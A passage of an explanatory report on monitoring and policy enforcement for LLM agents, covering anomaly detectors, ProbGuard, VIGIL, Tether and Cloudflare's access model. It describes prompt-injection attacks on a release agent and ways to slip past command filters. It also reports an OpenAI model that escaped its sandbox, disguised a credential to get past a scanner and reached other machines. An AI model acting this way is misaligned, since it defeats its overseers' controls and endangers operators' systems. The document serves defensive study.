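Detectors that rely on numbers like these also miss attacks that don't change the pattern of calls. The release agent calls `run_tests` and then `sign_release` whether or not the package is genuine. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content of calls and responses helps detection. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a coarse hash of the arguments scored about 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. With a numerical summary of what the arguments and responses meant, the same kind of detector scored 0.89, and a simpler type of classifier scored 0.975.

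### Whose normal behaviour?

An operator can build one baseline for each agent or one for each kind of task. Microsoft takes the first approach in Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting compromised accounts. The service establishes an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as access to unfamiliar resources. It also uses counts of failed access attempts and sudden rises in sign-ins, which can mean that somebody is reusing a stolen token. The security vendor CrowdStrike learns the habits of the agent's owner as well, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control*.

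A single baseline works for an agent that does one kind of task. The release agent may spend most days sorting bug reports and sign something only every few weeks, so an overall baseline would make every release look unusual. A separate baseline for releases solves this, but it is built from much less history. The task label determines which baseline applies, so the operator has to get it from the user's request or the scheduler, because an agent that labels its own task can choose the most permissive baseline.

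Activity that would be suspicious in a person is a poor sign of trouble in an agent. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, points out that an agent may legitimately work at three in the morning and contact dozens of services within seconds.

IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports a survey of 525 security professionals in which 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline for agents, though 87% claimed that behavioural baselining in general was mostly or fully working at their organisation. The survey was run by Abnormal AI, a vendor that sells behavioural monitoring. It therefore has a commercial interest in the first result, but the second does little to help its sales.

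The recorded history must also be free of attacks, because any attack under way during the recording becomes part of the baseline. A baseline can also go out of date, since a new model version or an extra tool may suddenly change how the agent works. The operator then has to accept either a flood of alerts or a period with no useful baseline.

### Scoring one session by hand

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis, describes a standard procedure that predates agents. Analysts divide the log into sessions, convert each session into a form that a program can compare, and compute a score. For the release agent, the simplest form is the sequence of tool names, and the simplest score is based on how often one tool has followed another.

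Suppose the operator's history gives these probabilities for the next call. The numbers are invented, and a session ends when the agent signs.

| After this call | `fetch_url` | `read_repo` | `run_tests` | `sign_release` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_url` | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| `read_repo` | 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| `run_tests` | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The surprise of a step with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. A step with probability one half has a surprise of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Signing after testing has probability 0.3, so its surprise is about 1.7 bits. Signing straight after a web fetch has probability 0.001, so its surprise is about 10 bits.

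In a normal release, the agent fetches the issue list, reads the code, runs the tests and signs. The three steps between these calls carry 0.74, 1.32 and 1.74 bits, for a total of 3.80. In the attacked release, the agent fetches the attacker's archive after running the tests and signs it immediately. The four steps carry 0.74, 1.32, 3.32 and 9.97 bits, for a total of 15.35.

Totals are misleading because they grow with session length. An agent that alternates between reading and testing seven times while fixing a difficult bug adds 16.3 bits to its total from that alone. Averaging over the steps removes this effect, but then an attacker can hide one strange step in a long session. For an agent that can do serious damage with one call, the score of the most surprising step is more useful. It is 1.74 bits in the normal release and 9.97 in the attacked one.

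If the agent has never signed straight after a fetch, as may be the case, a plain count gives that step a probability of zero and infinite surprise. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. After 1,000 recorded fetches with no signature next, and with four possible next tools, the estimate is 1/1,004, or about 0.001. After only 20 fetches it is 1/24, and the same step scores 4.6 bits. A new agent's detector therefore has too little data to tell a very suspicious step from a mildly uncommon one.

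To set a threshold, the operator scores harmless sessions that weren't used to build the table. If the most surprising step exceeds 8 bits in 5 sessions out of 500, a threshold of 8 bits will flag about 1% of harmless sessions. An operator with 20 sessions a day would get a false alarm roughly every five days. Since attacks are rare, most alerts would probably be false.

This threshold catches the attack above, but the static policy already stops that one. In the attack that gets past the policy, the agent uses `run_tests` to copy the archive over the real package, so the sequence is fetch, test, sign. Its most surprising step is the test after the fetch, at 4.35 bits, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 4 bits would catch this attack, but it would also flag the agent whenever it harmlessly runs the tests after reading a web page, which happens after about one fetch in twenty.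 A better solution is to give the detector more information than tool names, such as whether the package changed after the build.

### What happens after an alert

The operator can hold the suspicious call, revoke the token, suspend the agent or alert a person. Only holding the call can prevent a bad signature. Computing the surprise score for one step takes very little time, so the harness could wait for it before every signature.

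Many commercial systems work differently. Google's detector runs outside the live path so that it doesn't slow requests down. According to Help Net Security, an application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls once severity and probability exceed chosen limits. In the inventory example, the finding has critical severity and a probability of 95%, and the recommended actions include blocking `list_inventory` for that user. This would protect whatever part of the catalogue the agent hadn't copied yet.

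Revoking a token stops a thief from using it on another machine, which suspending the agent's process would not do, but it doesn't reverse signatures or payments already made. Microsoft offers a policy that blocks agent identities rated as high risk. The detections behind these ratings all run offline, so the policy blocks only what the agent tries afterwards. Administrators can also disable an identity manually while they investigate, as Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains.

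Alerting a person is the slowest response. Just over half of the organisations in Abnormal AI's survey typically need at least four hours to investigate and fix an anomaly of any kind. If the agent keeps running during that time, the alert mainly helps with the clean-up. Pausing the agent instead lets an attacker delay a release by posting an issue that makes the agent behave strangely.

### TraceAegis: learning the order of work

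TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues built at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, learns the order in which an agent usually calls its tools and the conditions under which it calls them. A table of tool pairs does not record why one call follows another.

The main example in TraceAegis is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It first gets a list of symptom keywords, then uses a triage tool to choose which departments to recommend, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact either one first. TraceAegis processes the histories of such runs in four steps.

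1. It gives every tool a level, so that the levels never go down along any past path. Tools that have occurred in both orders, such as the two departments' checklists, end up on the same level.
2. It splits each path into units with one tool from each level. The visit above becomes two units, one that leads to orthopaedics and one that leads to psychiatry.
3. A language model extracts a rule from each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It then merges similar rules, so that knee pain and arm pain become conditions of the same rule.
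4. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way. It flags the session if any unit has not occurred before. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the conditions match.

A session fails the order check if the agent fetches the orthopaedic checklist before asking about symptoms. A session that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry can pass that check but still fails on meaning, because the referral doesn't suit the symptom. A static tool policy would have allowed that referral.

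Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. They used F1, which combines the share of abnormal sessions caught with the share of alerts that are correct, to compare TraceAegis with the same language models reading the sessions unaided.

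| Detector, both using DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic F1 | Procurement F1 | Wrong content caught, clinic | Wrong content caught, procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.850 | 0.842 | 113 of 150 | 84 of 150 |
| TraceAegis | 0.965 | 0.932 | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The published rates imply about 10 false alarms per 300 harmless clinic sessions and 21 per 300 for procurement. Most of the benefit came from splitting the paths. When Liu and colleagues removed that step in a test with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.499 because the rules for different departments became mixed. Removing the conditions instead lowered it only to 0.892.

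Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's own agent, which searches code for vulnerabilities. The company's red team planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before finishing its checks, or run a script instead of fetching code from a normal address. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such sessions. They call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is only the share of attacks caught, and they don't report how many normal sessions TraceAegis flagged at this company.

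All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits the method, but the release agent alternates between reading and testing, and sometimes looks something up after a failed test. `fetch_url`, `read_repo` and `run_tests` would therefore all end up on one level. Under the published algorithm, TraceAegis would then split an ordinary release into three units that each pair one of these tools with `sign_release`. A fetch followed directly by a signature would match one of these units and pass the order check. The method also never discards a learned relation between tools, so an attack in the training history would remain part of normal behaviour until somebody rebuilt the model from clean data.

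### ProbGuard: estimating where a session is heading

How unusual a session is does not reliably indicate whether it will become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the probability that an agent will reach a state its operator has defined as unsafe. Wang and Wei worked on it with two of the researchers behind AgentSpec, the rule system from the previous section.

ProbGuard uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. Like the surprise calculation above, it adds one to each count before converting the counts into probabilities, but only for moves that the expert considers possible.

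Wang and Wei's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A simplified version needs three states: the stove is on and the robot is away (A), the stove is off and the task is over (S), and the robot has stayed away too long (U). Suppose a robot in state A stays there at the next step with probability 0.5, moves to S with probability 0.43 and to U with probability 0.07.

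Let *x* be the probability that a robot in state A ever reaches U. It can get there at once, or it can stay in A and face the same risk again, while from S it never gets there. Therefore

*x* = 0.07 + 0.43 × 0 + 0.5*x*,

so 0.5*x* = 0.07 and *x* = 0.14. The probability of staying safe is 0.86. The chance of an accident at the very next step is only 7%, so a monitor that looks one step ahead would underestimate the risk by half. With more states there is one such equation for each, and a program solves them together.

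ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In one of Wang and Wei's illustrations, the threshold is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt that includes the rule at risk and the evidence. It can also stop the run. Solving the equations took 430 milliseconds per decision, but storing the answers for each state in advance cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

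The household tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs per task to build each model.

| Response, and the safety probability that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

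When the robot was stopped early enough to prevent nearly all accidents, it completed about one task in ten. Warning the model worked better on both measures than stopping at 0.5. However, the tests included no attackers. These robots got into danger by accident and had no reason to ignore a warning, but an agent influenced by an injected instruction might ignore it.

The second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system whose decisions come from other kinds of neural network and hand-written code. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. It achieved that warning time at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead.

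Wang and Wei also prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability will be close to the true one. To get within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and Wei used 30 and say that their tests don't certify the models. The informative runs are those that end badly, and the household robot had plenty of them without monitoring. A release agent that has never signed a malicious package has no such runs, so its estimate would depend mostly on the 1s added to the counts.

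The proof doesn't help if the states leave out something important. In the stove example, the states record only whether the ten minutes are over, so ProbGuard assigns the same risk to a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago. Wang and Wei acknowledge that a crude choice of states can bias the estimates. Someone also has to define the unsafe state beforehand, so ProbGuard is useful for known dangers that build up slowly but much less useful for unforeseen misuse.

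### Detectors that use a language model or its attention

Counting an agent's calls takes little compute, but a formula based on those counts can't be used to determine why the agent opened a file. A language model can read the whole session and connect the file to the user's request, but an attacker may have written some of the text in that session.

Google's detector scans all traffic statistically and uses a language model to examine only the sessions that stand out. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, this design is meant to balance coverage against cost. An attack with ordinary statistics therefore never reaches the language model. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes another two-stage detector, which the company uses internally to look for agents that exceed their task and users who direct agents to do harm.

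*TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model specifically to check an agent's sequence of actions. The model checks at intervals during the run and, if it finds an error, halts the agent before its next step. It also identifies the step where the error began, so the agent can resume from there instead of starting again. Zavrak notes that this requires labelled examples of good and bad sessions for training and a model call for every check. He classes TraceAegis as a detector that needs no model call, but its semantic check does use one.

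MindGuard, which Zavrak also reviews, uses the attention weights of the agent's own model to trace which parts of the text influenced a tool call. These weights are numbers that govern how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. If the release agent's decision to sign drew heavily on the description of an unrelated tool, that description may be poisoned. Zavrak reports an average precision of 94% to 99% for this method on tool poisoning. It doesn't need a history of normal behaviour, which is an advantage for a new agent. But the operator has to run the model on its own hardware or persuade the supplier to release the attention weights, and a company that rents a model through an API normally gets only text.

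Zavrak's own detector needs neither attention weights nor a large language model, but it classifies a session only after it has ended.

### OpenAI's monitor for a long-running model

The most prominent deployment of this kind so far involves a model with little history of normal behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was built to work unattended for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed.

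In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained a credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user in its comments that this was the purpose. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

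OpenAI paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

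Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. An operator with production systems on those machines might have rated these actions as more severe.

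OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms. It says only that the monitor's first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It also doesn't explain how the monitor works, including whether it uses a language model, a statistical score or both. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour again.

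By the time of the post, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The monitor may be the reason, but OpenAI had also retrained the model and didn't report a test that separates the two effects. Incidents that the monitor missed would also be the hardest for OpenAI to observe.

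## Can the rules be written before the agent starts?

Operators turn to behavioural detection partly because they doubt that anyone can list in advance everything an agent may do. Defenders of static policy answer that company agents mostly repeat a small number of jobs, such as sorting the overnight alerts or reconciling two ledgers. Somebody can write one template for each job, listing the tools and data it needs. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, makes this case for the network company Cloudflare, and points out that the number of policies then depends on the number of different tasks, not on how often the agent runs.

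Critics think this underestimates how much an agent decides for itself. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time, because the same agent may take a different route through the same task on every run. They add that an agent that can execute code may even write a new tool, such as a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the operator's email tool. They regard this as an emerging risk because, at the time of writing, most agents in companies could not run code freely. The release agent, however, can run code freely through `run_tests`.

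The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Kaptein and colleagues also want deterministic rules that people write in advance, and even recommend templates, but they object to rules that test each call in isolation.

### Two allowed calls that leak a secret

Suppose the maintainers add a fifth tool, `post_comment`, so the release agent can answer people who report bugs. The repository also has a folder, `/project/security`, with reports of unfixed weaknesses in the project. The operator lets the agent read these reports because it needs them to work out which fixes belong in version 2.4.1.

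The agent then reads an issue containing injected instructions to read the newest report and quote it in a public comment. The checker allows `read_repo` because the file is inside the project and `post_comment` because the issue belongs to the project, so anyone can now read how to attack software that has no patch.

Per-call rules like Progent's can stop an agent from leaking a report in a comment only by forbidding it to read the report or to post the comment, and either ban prevents it from doing part of its job. A rule could search each comment for text from the report, but the agent might paraphrase it. The comment is dangerous because the agent read the report first, and a rule that tests one call at a time can't take that into account.

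### When the tool is a shell

Many coding agents have a general shell tool instead of separate tools for reading, fetching and signing. A `read_repo` call passes the file path as a separate argument, which a rule can check exactly, but a shell call passes the harness the whole command as one string, such as `cat security/report-17.md`.

A rule against commands that contain `security/` blocks `cat security/report-17.md`. It doesn't block `cat sec*/report-17.md`, because the shell expands the path only after the check, or a Python script that builds the name from pieces. An allowlist of commands is stricter, but it has to include the test runner, which executes whatever is in the test files.

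*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text of a command isn't enough to reliably predict which files and addresses it will use, but running the command to find out may itself leak the data.

### Policies on paths

A history-dependent policy is a fixed rule whose result depends on what the agent has already done in the run. People can still write, read and test it before the agent starts. For the release agent, such a rule could allow `post_comment` only until the agent opens anything in the security folder.

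Kaptein and colleagues give these policies a general form. A path *P* is the list of steps so far, each with its type, input and output. A policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent's identity, *s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The result is meant as the probability that *s* would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the function ignores *P* and Σ and returns 0 for a permitted kind of action and 1 for any other.

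The shared record matters when no single agent breaks a rule. In one example, a bank keeps its advisory and trading businesses separate. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal asks a trading agent for help, and the answer combines information from both sides. A checker that follows only one agent would find nothing wrong.

Kaptein and colleagues expect that most policies can check the whole path at every step using only a few stored values, such as the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps. One of their policies scores each attempt to send something outside by dividing that highest level by the top level of the scale. If the security reports have level 3 on a scale that ends at 4, every later comment scores 0.75.

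The engine combines the scores of all policies into *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π), and the operator chooses the values at which it pauses or blocks the agent. The formula treats violations of different policies as independent. Ten policies that each return only 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, so the engine may block an action that no single policy would stop. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and concede that the scores in the system they describe are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with real violation rates.

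That system comes from Kyvvu, where two of the paper's three authors work, and the paper reports no experiments. Its argument shows that some rules depend on the agent's history, which was already clear from the leaked security report. The argument can't show how many rules an operator would need or how much legitimate work they would stop.

### VIGIL: rules about order

VIGIL, the policy checker from Li and colleagues, has been tested on recorded runs. It turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output, and offers six forms of rule about the order of events. Two of them would serve the release agent:

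```
prec(  sign_release,
       run_tests with output matching "0 failed" )

until( read_repo with path matching "/project/security/*",
       human_approval,
       post_comment )
```

The first is a precedence rule, which lets the agent sign only if a clean test run came earlier. The second forbids the agent from commenting from when it reads a security report until a person approves. The remaining forms cover unconditional prohibitions and several kinds of obligation, such as a required response within a set number of steps.

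A rule can also require two events to involve the same value. Li and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent estimates the camera's own motion, uses the estimate to produce the final image mask, and validates only the mask. Their rule requires the agent to validate the same estimate it uses to produce the mask, so checking another file doesn't count.

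For the release agent, the operator could require that the file being signed is the same one that was tested. The log would have to record the file's hash, because the path would still match if an attacker swapped the file.

Before a call runs, VIGIL gives a solver the facts of the run and the condition the rule imposes. If they contradict each other, the run breaks the rule, and the solver identifies the event responsible. The check relies on a complete log, because VIGIL can't reliably detect a missing test run if some test runs go unrecorded.

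Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with other systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 violated the written instructions for the agent's tools.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model judge reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The choice of runs favoured VIGIL, because the researchers chose instructions they could check against a log and left out runs whose log lacked the evidence to judge them. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL caught 298 attacks and the model judge caught 297, with almost the same number of false alarms. History-dependent rules therefore hardly help except when the violation lies in the order of calls, where they help a great deal.

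VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The solver took 0.27 seconds, and a language model that translates the instructions into rules took most of the rest. An operator who stores the translated rules could avoid repeating the translation on each run.

In a second study, Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) and confirmed 34 violations among 44 alerts. In some cases, the agent broke a rule already in the skill's instructions. The instructions in a skill from the data company Databricks require the agent to stop if its command-line program is missing or older than version 0.292.0, but the agent carried on after the version check failed.

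In other cases nobody had written the rule. The security firm Trail of Bits' skills for testing software with random inputs spread a requirement about memory limits over several documents, without stating how it applied when the tools were used together. The researchers had to supply that rule themselves from the compiler's documentation. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. The Databricks case supports the defenders of written rules, because only enforcement was missing. The other two support the critics, because an enforcement system can't apply a rule that nobody thought of.

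### Tether: finding out what a command does

One of VIGIL's three misses happened inside a script, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, while the log showed a single call. Kaptein and colleagues have the same gap, and suggest treating each system call (a program's request to the operating system) as a step of its own. Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, does roughly this for agents with a shell:

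1. It starts the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that any changes go to a scratch copy.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
3. Tether translates the record into eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks these against the policy. If the policy permits them, Tether forwards the requests and copies the changes to the real file system. If not, it throws them away.

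The policy depends on labels instead of a list of past events. Each file has a confidentiality label, from public to secret, and an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. A copy gets the label of its source or its destination folder, whichever is stricter. When the agent reads a file, the file's label attaches to the agent's working memory, and from there to whatever the agent writes or sends.

Suppose the operator labels the security reports sensitive and lets only public material leave. If the agent copies a report to `/tmp/a`, then to `notes.txt`, and tries to upload the notes, Tether blocks the upload because both copies inherited the report's label. It would still let the agent upload a file copied from the public README.

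But if the agent reads the report into its context, Tether blocks everything the agent later tries to send, including a comment that the Windows build now works. Tether can't trace which sentences came from the report, so it treats all of them as if they might have.

The integrity labels could also help with signing. The operator could mark downloads from the issue tracker as untrusted and add a rule that only trusted files may go to the signing service. An archive from an issue would then stay untrusted even after it replaced the real package. But if the agent reads the issues and then writes the fix itself, the fix is untrusted too. The rule would send every such release to a person, as happens with payload commitment when nobody could register a hash.

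#### Typed file tools against a shell

Sistla and colleagues compare their labels with Dogwood, Amazon's extension of the Cedar policy language that lets rules refer to past events. In their example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site, but may not run the same upload command after overwriting the report with a confidential inventory.

With typed tools, a copy event records its source and destination, so a Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory in the past 24 hours and hasn't rewritten since. This rule separates the two uploads correctly, but it fails if the agent first copies the inventory to an intermediate file. Catching that requires a second rule, and a third copy requires a third rule. With *m* copy-like actions and chains of up to *k* copies, the operator must cover *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns, which comes to 120 for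 three actions and chains of up to four copies.

With a generic shell, each event is only a command string. The rule has to name the earlier `cp` command exactly, so it doesn't catch `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`. Amazon's own sandbox partly solves this with a special shell that records which files its built-in commands read and write. It doesn't record this for other programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`.

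An operator can instead forbid uploading any file that the agent wrote after reading the inventory. This rule catches chains of every length but also blocks harmless files. The comparison concerns what each language can express. It comes from the designers of one of the languages, who couldn't run Amazon's tools on their benchmarks.

#### Results on replayed runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two public benchmarks to measure Tether against Auto Mode, the model judge in Anthropic's Claude Code.

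| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs flagged, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score in the first row covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other depend on the meaning of some content, for example a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. No rule about data flows can detect such a change, which is the attack that worries the release agent's maintainers most. Many other runs use databases or background programs, which Tether can so far only block or refer to a person.

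The researchers also refined the policy on recorded benchmark runs. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tested them on the recordings, and the model revised them until the policy stopped blocking too much. The 4.7% is therefore probably lower than an operator would get in the first week on a new system.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected system files that the task hadn't mentioned, often while the agent was installing a package. Another 17 came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder. Tether treated the agent as having read the secret files in that folder and blocked what it did next. The test used recordings, so it can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task after a refusal.

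The tracer slowed the experiments noticeably, but Sistla and colleagues don't say by how much. They expect faster tracing tools to replace it. The prototype also decrypts web traffic only for simulated services, so an operator who wanted to check real uploads would need a proxy that can decrypt them.

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that no permitted sequence of actions of any length sends secret data to an outside host. The proofs give stronger assurance than any number of tests, but they cover only the abstract actions, not the tracer that produces them. When the researchers tested an early version against an attacking agent, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the tracer overlooked hard links, which give one file a second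 name. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

History-dependent rules add conditions to a policy. Silverlock prefers to give the agent few permissions, so there is less to judge. The Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, treats every run of a task as a new agent with its own permissions. It evaluates each action against the agent's identity, its task and the data it has already accessed.

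When a run starts, an access engine computes a capability ceiling. It takes the permissions in the approved template, keeps only those that both the person behind the task and the agent service hold, and then applies any limits set by the data's owners. The engine denies anything outside the ceiling. An identity broker issues a credential that expires with the task and works only with a key that the harness holds.

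Two separate layers enforce the ceiling. The harness checks tool calls, and a network boundary checks connections, including those a script opens itself. Because a DPoP proof doesn't cover a tool's arguments, the harness finalizes the complete request, including its recipient and arguments, before executing exactly that request.

The Trust Ratchet is the part that depends on history. The template lists certain events, such as reading protected data, and the permissions the agent loses when they occur. Not even a person can restore lost permissions during the run, whereas Progent lets a person approve wider permissions for a running agent. Work that needs a lost permission has to start as a new task in a fresh environment.

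#### The ledger example

Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts every night.

1. The scheduler starts the task with a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The agent may fetch a report from the payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance channel.
2. The agent fetches the report. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness keeps it back from the model while the ratchet removes access to the processor and to support cases. The harness releases the report only when every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If one fails to answer, the model never gets the report.
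3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries a direct connection to the processor, the network boundary refuses that as well.
4. The agent posts its summary. A separate program has already put the result into a fixed format of status fields and totals, with no free text, so the agent has no room to write out account details.

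This works because the second step closes the route out before the secret comes in, so it doesn't matter whether the model can resist the memo. The release agent's template could do the same by removing `post_comment` before `read_repo` returns a security report.

The example also shows that the ratchet can block legitimate work. The template permits support cases so that the agent can handle exceptions, but the agent loses that permission before it compares anything. If it finds a real discrepancy, it can't report it to the processor. Somebody has to authorise a second task, and if that task receives the protected figures, it starts with the same restrictions unless an authorised step declassifies the figures first.

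Silverlock predicts that coarse policies will deny some harmless activity, and uses the denials to improve the next template. An append-only log records what the enforcement points allowed and refused. A review process then proposes removing permissions that many successful runs never used and adding ones whose absence repeatedly made legitimate work fail. A policy owner decides whether to accept the changes, which apply only to later tasks. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

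This is the most complete answer to the claim that nobody can write the rules in advance, because it allows for mistakes in the first version. But it is a reference architecture from Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network layer it requires. Silverlock reports no attack tests or completion rates, and doesn't say how often templates need changing.

The model also assumes that each task is done on one person's authority. An agent in a shared channel may work for both Alice, who can see revenue figures, and Bob, who can't. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build end-to-end access control for this case.

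### Rules that a model drafts

Language models wrote the first drafts of the rules in VIGIL, Progent and Tether's tests, and those models can make the mistakes that the rules were meant to prevent.

One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a single missing word. The instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out "bulk", and VIGIL stopped an agent that was moving one appointment. When a prohibition loses a qualifier like this, it blocks harmless work and somebody soon complains. Permissions need closer review, because the same mistake in a permission lets the agent do more than anyone intended and may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

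As with Progent's policy updates, an attacker may have written some of what the drafting model reads. In VIGIL, the model's input includes the tool's instructions, along with names, scripts and samples of text from the run. A program then rejects any rule that uses terms the run doesn't contain, but it can't check whether the rule matches the meaning of the instructions. An operator can reduce this risk by having the rules drafted and stored before the agent reads anything from outside.

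The person who approves a draft should be responsible for the data or system it gives access to, because a user who wants a task finished has a reason to approve any access. Silverlock therefore requires the resource owner's support before a template gains a permission.

Reviewers also need something they can check, because few people will read Tether's 24 rules and their exceptions closely enough to find a gap. They can more easily judge a short statement such as "secret data never reaches an outside host" and let Lean confirm that the rules guarantee it. A language model may write that proof too, since Lean rejects a wrong one. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution for any new policy, which is to log what it would have blocked and start enforcing it only after comparing the log with real work.

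### What would settle the question

None of these four works measures how many open-ended tasks an agent completes under default deny, or how long people spend writing the rules. Tether's test policy allows whatever no rule forbids. VIGIL's rules can only prohibit things, so a new kind of action passes. The other two report no experiments.

The closest figure comes from VIGIL's comparison, in which Progent's per-call allowlists blocked 47 of 80 harmless runs because the written instructions rarely listed every safe command. This is weak evidence against static policies, because the allowlists came from documents that weren't written as policies, and no operator could correct them after the first refusals.

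In a fair test, operators would write templates from a set of past tasks, and agents would then run under default deny on tasks the operators hadn't seen. The test would include repetitive work, such as the nightly reconciliation, and open-ended work, such as using a shell to find and fix a reported bug. The researchers would run attacks alongside these tasks and count the tasks completed with and without the policy, the hours spent on writing and review, and the requests for new permissions.

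The most informative result would be how the frequency of requests changes over time. If requests become rare after the first few dozen tasks, templates are practical even for open-ended work. If every new bug needs another permission, the operator will approve rules about as often as he would otherwise have approved actions.

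## Can detection be accurate and fast enough?

If operators cannot foresee every rule an agent needs, they will want behavioural detection to catch what the rules miss. But even a good detector may fall short, because attacks can be so rare that nearly every alert is false, or so quick that they finish before anyone responds.

### The base-rate problem

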